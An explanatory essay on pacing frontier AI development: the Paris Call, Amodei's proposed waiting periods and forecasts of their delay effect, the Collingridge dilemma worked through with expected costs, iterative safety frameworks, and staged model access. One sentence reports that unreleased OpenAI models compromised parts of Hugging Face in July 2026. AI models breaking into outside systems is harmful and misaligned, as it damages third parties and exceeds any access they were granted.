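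On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing warnings is useful even in a small group, because each member learns from the others, but a slowdown would be much harder to sustain without Google or any Chinese developer.

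Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. It would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.

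Unlike a pledge, a law like this would cover American developers that don't want to join, and companies could follow it without an agreement with their rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the law. But an American law would not directly slow developers in China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow them indirectly, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This effect would be smaller if Chinese developers were making most of their progress independently.

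Besides delaying pretraining by six weeks, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

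The waiting periods have more effect, provided companies keep to them throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. Since both analyses use the same forecasting model, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

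Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. That seems about right if the aim is to gain time. The wait could matter more as a precedent, since Lifland sees some value in practising the technique and rivals could copy it with little effort. But Anthropic has called it an experiment, so rivals have little reason to treat the company as a committed minority that will continue whatever they do.

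### Acting early or waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Some people want to set AI norms early because they expect practices to become harder to change over time. A rule that six companies could agree on today could be much harder to introduce once thousands of businesses depend on the practice it would restrict. Others want to wait because they think too little is known, so an early rule may target the wrong danger or require a useless test, and may itself become locked in.

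Whether developers should adopt a rule now or wait can depend on how likely they are to need it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they need the rule, and nobody will know for five years. By then, changing an established practice will cost 20 units, whether the practice is permissive or restrictive. If developers wait, they have a 60% chance of having to make that change, for an expected cost of 12. If they adopt the rule now, they have a 40% chance of having to undo it, for an expected cost of 8. If the chance that they need the rule is only 30%, the expected cost is 6 for waiting and 14 for adopting it now.

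If developers can adopt the rule in a form with a reversal cost of only 2, the expected cost of acting early falls to 0.8 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, making it the better choice in both. The calculation leaves out any harm or lost benefit during the five years, but it explains why Collingridge himself favoured decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes a similar case for safety frameworks. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, so Karnofsky suggests that companies publish rough commitments early, try them out and improve them, much as they do with software. On this view, critics should worry less about whether the first version is rigorous than about whether the company keeps revising it and answers the questions it left open. Karnofsky discloses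 that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Companies have since revised their frameworks many times, with mixed results. Anthropic replaced a testing schedule that was producing hurried work, but it also dropped its promise to pause. A rule that is easy to correct is also easy to abandon under pressure. One partial solution is to make only the basic duty hard to change. For example, a company could replace its tests freely but would need an outside body's approval for any reduction in overall protection.

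Laws are harder to revise because every amendment starts a new political fight. Karnofsky notes that even creating an agency to update the rules is difficult to reverse, since it gives people powers they may not want to lose. He suggests starting with bodies that can publish advice but not enforce it, then strengthening or weakening them according to how much credibility they earn. This would limit the damage from a bad early rule, but a body that can't enforce its advice may be unable to establish a practice that developers dislike.

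Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is more time to act than the dilemma implies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people and organisations adopt new technologies slowly, even when the technologies improve quickly. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because they first had to reorganise production. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If dependence on AI grows this slowly, changing a practice in five years might cost 4 instead of 20, and the expected cost of waiting in the first case above would be 2.4.

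Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for uses such as medicine, where hospitals have to test a product and change how they work before relying on it. It is weaker for harms that don't depend on wide adoption, because a criminal needs only one copy of a dangerous open-weight model. They also expect risks to come mainly from deployment, but the OpenAI models that compromised parts of Hugging Face in July 2026 were still unreleased.

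### Keeping choices open

A legislature that wants to act without committing itself permanently can give a law a review date or an expiry date. If it does nothing by that date, a law with a review date stays in force, while a law with an expiry date ends. A legislature too divided to act would keep a bad law that had a review date and lose a good law that had an expiry date. A review date is therefore better for a rule whose absence could be catastrophic, and an expiry date is better for a rule that might entrench a few companies.

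Letting a law expire can also show whether a practice has become self-sustaining, as in the proposed test with a six-month rule. If developers stop testing when the law lapses, either they never preferred the new practice or the law ended too soon, as happened in the model when the cost cut lasted four periods instead of five. A known end date makes the second problem worse, because a developer that expects everyone to stop has less reason to build a testing team. The legislature could reduce this risk by letting the law expire only after a certain number of developers have adopted the practice.

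Staged access, in which a developer offers hosted use of a model before publishing its weights, lets the developer change course without further legislation. Suppose 5 of every 100 models have a dangerous ability that testers miss, and three months of hosted use would reveal it in 4 of them. A developer that published all the weights at once would make 5 dangerous models permanently available, while one that offered hosted access first could withhold 4 of them. The drawback is that people who need the weights of the 95 harmless models must also wait three months, while the developer keeps control. The approach also works only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when it finds a problem, even though its customers expect them.

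Variety among developers may help an industry correct its mistakes. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* describes groups in which people tend to copy one another and can get stuck with a poor choice. Members who always oppose the current majority help such a group abandon that choice, and return to it if it becomes the best one again. A rule that made every developer follow the same practice would remove these dissenters. Exempting a few developers would preserve some variety, but for open weights a single exemption could defeat the rule.
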